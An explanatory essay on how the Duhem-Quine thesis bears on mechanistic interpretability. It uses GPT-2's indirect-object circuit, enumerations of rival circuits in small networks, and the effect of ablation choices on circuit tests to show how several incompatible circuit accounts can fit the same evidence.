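# Duhem-Quine underdetermination in mechanistic interpretability: rival circuit explanations of the same behaviour and the role of simplicity

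## What did Duhem and Quine argue, and what is a circuit explanation?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of trained neural networks by identifying the internal mechanisms that produce it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists these mechanisms as features, circuits and learned algorithms. In the philosophy of science, the Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, holds that scientists can test a hypothesis only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the other assumptions is false. Philosophers discuss this as a form of underdetermination, in which the available evidence does not settle what to believe. Interpretability researchers face underdetermination when two incompatible descriptions of a network's inner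 workings fit all their experiments, and when a description fails a test but its defenders can blame the test.

### Duhem's argument

Duhem published the argument in *La Théorie physique* (1906), translated into English as *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. He started with physiology, where testing looked easy. A physiologist who believes that the anterior roots of the spinal nerve carry the motor fibres can cut one of those roots and see whether part of the body loses movement while keeping sensation. Duhem argued in the chapter "Physical Theory and Experiment" that physicists cannot test a hypothesis so directly, because they need theory even to adjust and read their instruments.

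His best-known example concerns light. Newton's emission theory took light to be a stream of tiny projectiles, attracted and repelled by the matter they pass through. Together with several other assumptions, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied the opposite. François Arago proposed a way to compare the two speeds, Léon Foucault turned it into a workable experiment, and light proved to be slower in water. Arago concluded that the emission theory was false. Duhem thought this rash, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about the forces that water and air exert on the projectiles, and Foucault's measurement showed only that something in the whole group of assumptions was false. Duhem believed that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to do so.

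Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, sets the reasoning out as a schema. Let T be the theory, A the auxiliary assumptions (the further claims that a scientist needs in order to derive the prediction) and O the predicted observation:

If T and A, then O. Not O. Therefore not (T and A).

Logic alone does not determine which assumption to give up when a prediction fails, and Duhem described a case in which a physicist used this freedom. Otto Wiener tested F. E. Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates, and the interference bands that the claim implied did not appear. Henri Poincaré then showed that Neumann's claim survives if one measures the intensity of light by the mean potential energy of the vibrating medium instead of the usual measure, its mean kinetic energy.

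Duhem made a separate argument against "crucial experiments", which are meant to prove one theory by refuting its rival. Even if every auxiliary assumption were beyond doubt and Foucault had refuted the theory that light consists of projectiles, this would prove the wave theory only if light had to be one or the other. Duhem thought physicists could never be sure they had considered every possibility. James Clerk Maxwell had already proposed another, that light is a periodic electrical disturbance.

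### Quine's wider version

Quine came to the problem through a dispute about language. Many empiricists held that some statements are true purely because of their meaning ("all bachelors are unmarried") and others because of facts. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) denied that anyone had managed to draw this boundary. He described knowledge as a single fabric, from geography to logic, that touches experience only along its edges. Our statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", and when experience conflicts with them we have wide latitude over which to change. Quine wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided that we are willing to change enough of our other beliefs. For example, if an observation conflicted with the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street, most people would revise that statement, but they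 could instead dismiss the observation as a hallucination or, at the extreme, amend a law of logic.

People do not use all this latitude. They prefer to disturb the existing system as little as possible, and Quine wrote that the parts of science away from direct experience have one objective, "the simplicity of laws". He regarded both preferences as pragmatic.

Quine's passage about the corporate body did not cite Duhem in 1951. A parallel edition of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, which prints the 1951 and 1961 versions together, shows that the footnote crediting him appeared only in the later text. Gillies considers the joint label something of a misnomer anyway. Duhem confined his thesis to physics, whereas Quine extended it to every statement, including those of mathematics. Duhem also had a limited group of hypotheses in mind, while Quine wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is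 the whole of science". Gillies sides with Duhem on the size of the group, since the astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey. Duhem also had a theory of "good sense", the judgement a scientist uses to decide when to stop defending a hypothesis that logic would still allow. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the projectile theory of light for years by adjusting auxiliary assumptions, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

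Gillies proposes a compromise. It applies the thesis to high-level hypotheses in any field, but limits the group of hypotheses tested together and leaves room for good sense. This modest version is the one that suits neural networks, because a careful researcher could list most of the many assumptions behind an experiment on a network.

### Two kinds of underdetermination

Duhem's two arguments concern different problems, which Stanford (2023), in *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, calls holist and contrastive underdetermination. In holist underdetermination, a prediction based on a set of beliefs fails, and the failure doesn't show which belief is false. For example, someone fits a new bulb, presses the switch and gets no light. This result is equally compatible with a fault in the bulb, the switch, the fuse or the wiring.

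Contrastive underdetermination occurs when more than one theory fits the same body of evidence. In Stanford's example, a shopper has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. One orange and eight apples would fit, and so would two oranges and six apples. No prediction has failed, so there is no assumption to blame. More evidence could settle the question, since anyone who learned that the shopper bought eight pieces of fruit could work out that two were oranges.

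Solving one problem does not solve the other. Even after finding out which assumption failed, a scientist might still have several theories that fit the data. Someone with only one theory might still not know what to revise when a prediction fails.

Philosophers disagree about how much this threatens science. Larry Laudan objected that Quine had shown what people can do when evidence goes against them, but not that doing it is always reasonable. Stanford thinks this objection moves too fast, because Quine counts the principles of reasonable revision among the beliefs that can be revised. That seems right about Quine, but it matters less for a researcher with a particular failed experiment, who shares most of those principles with her critics and can argue from them.

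### A network and one of its behaviours

GPT-2 small, the standard test model in circuit research, is an early language model from OpenAI. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It attends to certain tokens, meaning it puts weight on them, and adds information about them to a running sum that later components use as input. Other components, the MLPs, process each position on its own. The numbers a component produces on a given input are its activations.

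In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how this model completes sentences that mention two names. If the text so far is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Over 100,000 examples, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and measured 79.7% accuracy, a lower figure that probably reflects a different way of scoring.

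Wang and colleagues treated the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour, and theirs has 26 attention heads in seven groups. A circuit explanation adds a claim about what the parts compute. Here the claim is that they carry out a three-step algorithm, which finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

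They worked backwards from the output. Three Name Mover Heads in the late layers attend to names earlier in the sentence, mostly to "Mary", and copy what they attend to into the prediction. Four S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject), a little earlier in the model, reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John". They use information from Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first, and from Induction Heads, which detect the same repetition less directly, using the output of Previous Token Heads. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, which perhaps protects against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads take over if a researcher disables the regular Name Movers.

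This circuit is now well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 described it from memory when asked, though it credited Anthropic with work done mainly at Redwood Research. Its answer also described the S-Inhibition Heads as suppressing the subject's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues describe them as changing what other heads attend to. The two accounts involve the same heads but attribute different computations to them, so they are different explanations of the same circuit.

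### Ablation, patching and mappings

Duhem likened the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect a living patient to make a diagnosis. He contrasted the doctor with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart. A researcher with a network on her computer seems more like the watchmaker, because she can read every weight and switch off any part. Switching a part off is called ablation, and it looks much like the physiologist's cut.

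Unlike the physiologist, a researcher who ablates a network component must choose a value to replace it, because later components will still take some number as input. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a reference set of sentences. These sentences kept the templates but contained three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and the average gave no information about the answer. Treating a drop in performance as proof that a head matters therefore requires an auxiliary assumption, in Duhem's sense, that the substitute value removes the relevant information and little else.

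Ablation also provides the usual measure of a circuit's quality, faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the MLPs running. Their circuit's margin fell 0.46 short of the full network's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input, then lets the rest of the network run. Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement called path patching, in which the new value travels only along chosen connections. When the same operation is used to test a claim about computation, it is called an interchange intervention. For example, the base input could be the sentence about Mary and John, and the source input the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. The proposed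 algorithm might have a variable for the position of the repeated name, which is the second name in the base sentence and the first in the source. If that variable is given its source value while the base sentence stays the same, the algorithm discards "Mary" and returns "John". The researcher copies the corresponding activations from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network also switches to "John".

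The word "corresponding" also presupposes a mapping, a rule for which activations stand for which variable, and somebody has to supply it. The mapping may assign a variable to the outputs of a few heads or, as in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), to directions that run across many neurons. Wang and colleagues in effect compared two mappings for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. When they patched in outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position, the model's margin fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads seem to carry the position where the repeated name first occurred, and very little information about which name it was.

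The usual score for such tests is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm exactly abstracts the network if this accuracy is 100%. Some papers, including *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), also call this proportion faithfulness, so it can be confused with the ablation measure of the same name.

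### Equivalent on what evidence?

Many algorithms can perform the same task, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, name this as a common reason for looking inside networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this to Quine, noting that several circuit hypotheses may explain the same inputs and outputs and that interventions could narrow them down. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they agree on every observation, but the term means little unless the observations are specified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that any judgment of empirical equivalence is relative to a state of science, because instruments and auxiliary assumptions change.

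In the indirect object task, the rules "output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" give identical answers on all the template sentences. They give different answers once a remark such as "Mary had a good day" stands between the trip to the store and John's gift, because both names then occur twice. On such passages GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the originals. This is evidence for duplicate detection, although a model that relied on it alone should presumably have done even worse.

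Different circuits can likewise match the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit without the negative and backup heads, and its margin differed from the network's by only 0.1, less than the full circuit's did. They then removed the same heads from each circuit and from the whole network and compared the results. Only the full circuit stayed close to the network when they removed heads at random or a group at a time, but both circuits failed badly when they searched for the worst-case set of heads to remove.

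A claim that two circuit accounts are empirically equivalent therefore has to name its class of evidence. Three classes cover most of the published work:

- outputs only: what the intact network predicts on a stated set of inputs;
- outputs under ablation: what it predicts once a researcher has removed chosen components, given a stated substitute value;
- outputs under interchange interventions: what it predicts once a researcher has copied in activations from another input, given a stated mapping.

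## How many circuit accounts can fit the same behaviour?

Papers about circuits usually refer to "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. The explanation of a behaviour is likewise identifiable if exactly one candidate passes the accepted tests.

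Counting candidate explanations requires a rule for when two of them conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they aim to explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Under this rule, a description of single neurons does not conflict with a description of whole layers, because the two simplify the network differently. The rule counts two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in location, though it is debatable whether such explanations are rivals.

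### Every account of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways, which correspond to the two ways researchers work on large models.

Méloux and colleagues began their first search with circuits. They listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each surviving circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. They required each reading to be consistent, meaning that running a neuron and then translating its activation into a 0 or 1 had to give the same result as translating its inputs first and then applying the gate.

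In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with an algorithm, a formula for XOR such as "at least one input is on, but not both", and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They accepted a mapping only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. They left out any mapping that a broader one already contained, and called the rest minimal.

In one XOR network, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 readings in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula. So neither output tests nor interchange interventions broke the tie. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source input for each variable. A language task has far more pairs, and some of them might break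 the tie.

Méloux and colleagues printed all 24 readings of one circuit from a second network of the same size. So many readings are possible because a neuron's activation is a number on a continuous scale, and someone has to decide where 0 ends and 1 begins. One neuron in this circuit computes NAND (off only when both inputs are on) if the cut is at −0.003, but NOR (on only when both inputs are off) if the cut is at 0.321. Nothing in the network's behaviour favours either cut.

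The printed list also shows that the totals are inflated. Its 24 readings come from six ways of placing the cuts, each with four sets of gate names that differ only on combinations of values that never occur. For example, one neuron receives a NAND signal and a NOR signal. NOR is never on while NAND is off, and that is the only case in which "OR" and "copy the first signal" would give different results. The algorithm-first search of this network has a similar problem. Four of the 56 possible formulas had valid mappings, but the two shortest, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which state of a neuron they call 1. The network with 159 mappings also looks unusual, since the average in a later comparison was about ten. A stricter count would be much lower, but it would still leave six readings of one circuit, and identifiability allows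 only one.

### Wider networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the larger networks had too many subnetworks to check and the search skipped any that contained more than about two-thirds of the network.

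The number of accounts also depends on how many tasks a network learns. When Méloux and colleagues kept the width at three and trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of accounts per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then levelled off. They had expected this, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity. Language models are much wider than these networks, which would give them vastly more accounts if the trend with width continued, but they also learn far more tasks, which could reduce the number. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

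Their only test on more realistic data used a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers had 128 neurons, but it ended in three layers of three neurons and a single output. They searched this last part as a separate network and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. If the early layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This is only limited evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks.

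Some untrained networks with random weights happen to compute a logic gate, and these also had several valid accounts, so training does not seem to cause the problem. The tests seem too loose to single out one account from the many available subnetworks and cuts, which would be a reason to expect several valid accounts in larger models too.

### Circuits that avoid one another in GPT-2

Finding two good circuits with little in common would be enough to show that a behaviour has no unique circuit, even though nobody can list every subnetwork of a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such pairs in GPT-2 small, mainly on the indirect object task. They adapted DiscoGP, a method from Yu, Niu and colleagues' *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024).

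DiscoGP learns a mask, a set of on-off switches for parts of the model. It can switch off individual weights as well as the connections between components, but Chen and colleagues used it only on the connections and left every weight as it was. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of these edges if each attention head has separate inputs for its queries and keys (which determine the tokens it attends to) and its values (which determine what it passes on). Each edge e has an adjustable score l_e, and σ(l_e), a number between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the search favours keeping it. Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks, adjusts the scores to reduce a total penalty:

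L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first term rewards getting the task right, the second rewards using few edges, and the third rewards making the rest of the network fail at the task. Chen and colleagues added the fourth, a penalty for overlap with circuits already found. It is the sum of σ(l_e) over the edges in R, divided by the size of E, where R is the set of edges in those circuits and E is the set of all edges. Each λ sets the weight of its term. The search can still reuse an old edge, but only if the edge helps enough to outweigh the penalty.

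Chen and colleagues call a circuit a "sheaf" if it can do the task alone when edges outside it contribute zero. They count an answer as correct whenever the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

Chen and colleagues found two circuits that both scored 100%. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, with 96 in common. That is 4.1% of all the edges that appear in either circuit, about twice the chance level, though they describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 = 46 edges, or 1.9%. The difference matters because the search was meant to avoid shared edges and still kept more than random selection would have.

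Searches without the penalty agree much more. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random starting point, two circuits overlapped by 18.5%. They also ran 20 searches with the penalty and 20 without it, and the edges that all 20 circuits share are just as informative:

| Circuits for the indirect object task | Edges in each | Edges common to all | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, new random start only | 897 and 971 | 292 | 27 |
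| Two, with overlap penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 46 |
| Twenty, new random starts only | 987 on average | 20 | 0 |
| Twenty, with overlap penalty | 929 on average | 11 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise how few edges all the circuits share, and conclude that the circuits do not converge on a shared core. But the set of shared edges will shrink as more circuits are compared, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edge at all. The 11 edges common to all 20 circuits also score over 90% on the task by themselves. Together the 20 circuits used 7,382 different edges, whereas random ones would have used about 14,300. The results refute the idea that only one set of edges can do the task, but they also suggest that some edges matter much more than others.

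The same method found pairs of accurate circuits for eight other tasks, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing" and completing the documentation of a Python function. Accuracies ranged from 91% to 100% and overlaps from 5.1% to 11.0%. On Pythia-160M, another small language model, the pattern was similar but the circuits were worse, averaging 79.6% accuracy on the indirect object task with the penalty.

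### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 common edges for the smallest subset that still worked, and found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), and then to the output.

This route is surprising because Wang and colleagues had identified head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover Head, which attends mainly to the right name and makes it less likely. The missing edges probably explain the result. Nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend to all tokens equally. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, it will lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. On this explanation, the three edges solve the task by a method that is not used in the intact GPT-2, where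 the same head attends selectively.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether any of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. In a chain, breaking one link should do as much damage as breaking two, so this result suggests that the edges also matter through their interaction with the rest of the model. Without any of the three edges, the search found no circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%.

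Chen and colleagues did find good circuits without the three-edge core after they split the task in two. In half of the test sentences, the right answer is the first name mentioned ("Jason and Dustin found a necklace... Dustin gave it to"), and in the other half it is the second. They take the new circuits as evidence that even the core is dispensable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives some support for splitting, since it argues that a model may handle examples of one task by different mechanisms and that a single circuit can mix them together. But splitting this task also makes it easier. If the answer is always the second name, a circuit can output that name without checking which one was repeated. Such a circuit explains a different behaviour, so it is not a rival account of the original one.

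### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Components of a language model add their outputs to a shared running sum, so contributions from many sources overlap (superposition), and different combinations can produce nearly the same total. Different sets of edges can therefore have the same effect on the answer.

The proof turns this into a counting argument. It assumes that each edge e adds a fixed contribution s_e to the model's outputs on the test prompts, apart from a small error, and that no entry of s_e is larger than B. A circuit with s edges then has an effect equal to the sum of its s_e. If effects within a distance δ of each other count as the same, the number of distinguishable effects is at most about (2sB/δ + 1)^D, where D is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of outputs measured on each. If there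 are more ways to choose s edges from the total than there are distinguishable effects, at least two circuits must have indistinguishable effects. With enough circuits per effect, two circuits with indistinguishable effects must also have few edges in common. If the model's answer outscores the alternatives by a clear margin, a small change in the outputs does not alter the answer.

Assuming fixed contributions is a strong assumption. It is plausible when a researcher removes a few edges, but these circuits leave out about 97% of them, and what a component adds depends on what it receives. The counting argument also works only for small test sets. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per attention head and one per MLP, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and at most 2^156, or about 10^47, circuits. If each measured output had ten distinguishable values, the guarantee would disappear at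 around 47 measurements. Using the full graph of 32,500 edges would raise that limit to roughly 1,900 measurements for circuits of 1,000 edges.

Chen and colleagues also need both circuits to agree with the full model, but the counting argument shows only that the circuits agree with each other, which could happen because both are wrong in the same way. The proof assumes closeness to the full model instead of deriving it. The theorem therefore establishes only that two sets of edges with little overlap will both be accurate if both stay close to the model's outputs. Whether such sets exist in GPT-2 is an empirical question.

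### Found or built?

A more basic objection to the experiments is that searching for a mask may construct a mechanism instead of finding one, because trying combinations of thousands of switches until the output is right is a kind of training.

In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this kind of training to adapt BERT and similar earlier language models to new tasks, switching off some weights and leaving the rest unchanged. On eleven tasks, including sentiment classification and reading comprehension, masked BERT scored within 0.7 points of a version whose weights were retrained in the ordinary way. Different random starts gave different masks with similar performance. Chen and colleagues observed the same non-uniqueness, but here no one would claim that each mask had found a mechanism already present in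 the model. A mask over 32,500 edges has less freedom than these masks, which covered millions of weights, but choosing between two names is also easier than most of the tasks Zhao and colleagues used.

A scrambled network provides a more direct check, since it has no mechanism to find. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) permuted the internal weights of a trained model so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then ran several circuit searches on it. All the searches did much better on the intact model, so they do respond to something that training put there. But a mask search that replaced everything outside the circuit with zero also made progress on the scrambled model. It made only some progress when it used activations from another input instead. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that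 such methods are more likely to find circuits that do not exist. Chen and colleagues' main experiments also combine a learned mask with replacement by zero.

Other work gives a mixed picture of what random networks contain. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) cites a method that extracts well-performing subnetworks from networks with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for interpretable features, not circuits, in untrained copies of three language models. The search recovered none of 175 features in two of the copies and 11 in the third. Running the search with the overlap penalty on a scrambled GPT-2 would be a good control for the GPT-2 results. If it produced pairs of accurate circuits there too, the pairs in the real model would not be very informative.

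Chen and colleagues' own figures give two further reasons for doubt. The first is how the model performs when a circuit is removed. They write that the alternative circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. If so, the model should still manage the task without the 1,158-edge circuit, because it keeps 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges. But it scores 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Neither fits the idea of two independent mechanisms working side by side. The third term of the search penalty is partly responsible for the low score, since it favours circuits whose removal breaks the model.

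The second reason is the goal of the search. A circuit that favours the right name may be unfaithful in every other respect, for example by giving both names tiny probabilities. Conmy and colleagues warned that searches can overshoot when they optimise a task score. Some of their circuits for the indirect object task favoured the right name by more than 15 logits, whereas the model's own margin was 4.11. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the goal with a different mask method, Edge Pruning. When it optimised only the task, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, that overlap rose to 34%, and average accuracy was still 97%. They suggest that the stricter goal makes the search keep edges that contribute to the model's general output and not to the task. But faithfulness means reproducing the network's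 output, so much of the variety seems to have come from a weak test, although an overlap of 34% is still far from a unique circuit.

My best reading of this evidence would be incomplete without the searches that do not learn a mask at all.

ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' method, goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one whose loss makes little difference. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within a layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 were common to all runs. A toy example from Conmy and colleagues suggests why order matters. If either of two inputs is enough to switch a component on, ACDC removes the first one it visits, because the second is still enough, and then has to keep the second. Reversing the order keeps the other input instead, so the two circuits are halves of one redundant mechanism.

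### Evidence from larger models

Tests on larger models do not settle whether the toy results carry over, partly because they measure different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that circuits can change substantially when researchers replace their examples with equivalent ones or paraphrase the prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, found circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100% when it repeated its search with three random seeds and different subsets of the data. None of these searches was designed to avoid an earlier circuit, so high overlap shows that a method is stable but does not rule out alternative circuits.

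Overlap between circuits also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLPs, recur across examples of a task but are much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. The GPT-2 pair with 4.1% of edges in common likewise shares 64% of its components. However, the two circuits contain 68% and 73% of all components, and random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

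*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides the closest equivalent of the toy enumeration in larger models. It uses questions that take two steps to answer. One asks, in effect, for the villain in the film whose main character is Simba, and the answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually changed the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, here "Simba". Doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

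Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Often a few neurons were enough to change the preference, and sometimes just one was. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the preference in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. This kind of non-uniqueness therefore occurs in pretrained language models, though not for every question.

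These results show which neurons can change an answer, but not necessarily which neurons compute it, since two separate groups might both interfere with the same computation. Alternative groups were also more common when the right answer had a small lead. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where it led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 where it led by more. A small lead is easier to overturn, so many different groups of neurons could do it. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after looking at the results for one of the models, and treats the pattern as exploratory.

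## How can a circuit account survive evidence against it?

Several circuit accounts can pass the same tests, and failing a test doesn't necessarily refute an account. By Duhem's argument, if a circuit account H and auxiliary assumptions A1 to An together imply an observation O, and O doesn't occur, anyone who wants to keep H can reject one of the assumptions instead.

In circuit research, O is usually a prediction that performance will fall when a researcher ablates only the circuit, or that it will hold up when she ablates everything else. Papers rarely list the assumptions behind these predictions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions that its causal claims require. A second audit, of 30 papers, found no such section either. Many papers presented a good score, such as high faithfulness, as enough to establish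 the causal claim. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

For an ablation experiment, such a list would include at least five assumptions: that the replacement value is suitable, that the output metric captures the behaviour, that the test inputs are representative, that the experiment keeps and removes parts at the right level of detail, and that the rest of the network works as it did before the ablation. If the account also describes what the parts compute, a sixth assumption is that it matches parts to computations correctly.

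### The replacement value

Zero is a common replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a way to calculate how far from neutral a value is, for a component whose activation differs between two contrasting inputs. Let a be the activation on the input in use, and m the midpoint between a and the activation on the other input. A replacement value v then delivers the dose

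λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between the two inputs, and −1 substitutes the value from the other input. Suppose a component outputs 5 on the first input and 3 on the second, so the midpoint m is 4. Setting the component to zero then gives a dose of −4 on the first input and +4 on the second. This ablation is meant to remove the component's information, but it pushes the network hard towards the wrong answer on the first input and towards the right answer on the second. Mean ablation is neutral only if the mean equals the midpoint.

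Resampling, which replaces a component's value with its value on another input, has its own bias. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this on a task where Pythia-2.8B names an athlete's sport. Guessing among the three possible sports would score 33%, and the model scored about that when they replaced every component with its mean. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it scored 0%, because those values are evidence for a wrong answer.

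The choice of replacement values can decide whether a circuit passes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components its method identified and replaced everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% with resampled values. When the same components were removed and the rest kept, the results varied by only seven percentage points. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an even larger effect. Its circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions were built and tested with values from an altered prompt. When mean ablation was used instead, the circuits from two models scored 0.00, while one from a third model still scored 0.92. The results are consistent with sensitivity to the replacement values increasing as more connections are ablated, which would also explain why tests that keep only a small circuit are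 so fragile.

No replacement value is always the most favourable to a circuit. Zero was the most favourable in *Through the Looking Glass*, and Miller and colleagues got higher scores from means than from resampled values on the indirect object task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. So a researcher whose account fails under one value has a fair chance of finding another under which it passes, and can usually give a respectable reason for switching.

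Sometimes switching the ablation method also changes the question being asked. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its mechanism was known. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. The circuit can leave the connection out under resampling, which puts the same information back. An earlier study had judged three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or approximated resampling, and none of them fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the resampling circuit instead. All three recovered it perfectly.

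They draw the same lesson for indirect objects. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, while mean ablation suits someone who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between the names. A defender who switches from zero to mean ablation after the circuit fails a test may therefore have replaced a broad claim with a narrower one. That is legitimate if she acknowledges the change, but the broad claim has still failed.

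### Metrics, inputs and levels

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the indirect object circuit. Its published score of 87% came from a test that ablated whole attention heads, although the account specifies the connections between them. That test keeps every connection among the retained heads, including those the account leaves out, so it tests a less specific claim. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the token positions the account specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. The circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, so it did not reproduce the model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because the test on connections matches the original hypothesis best.

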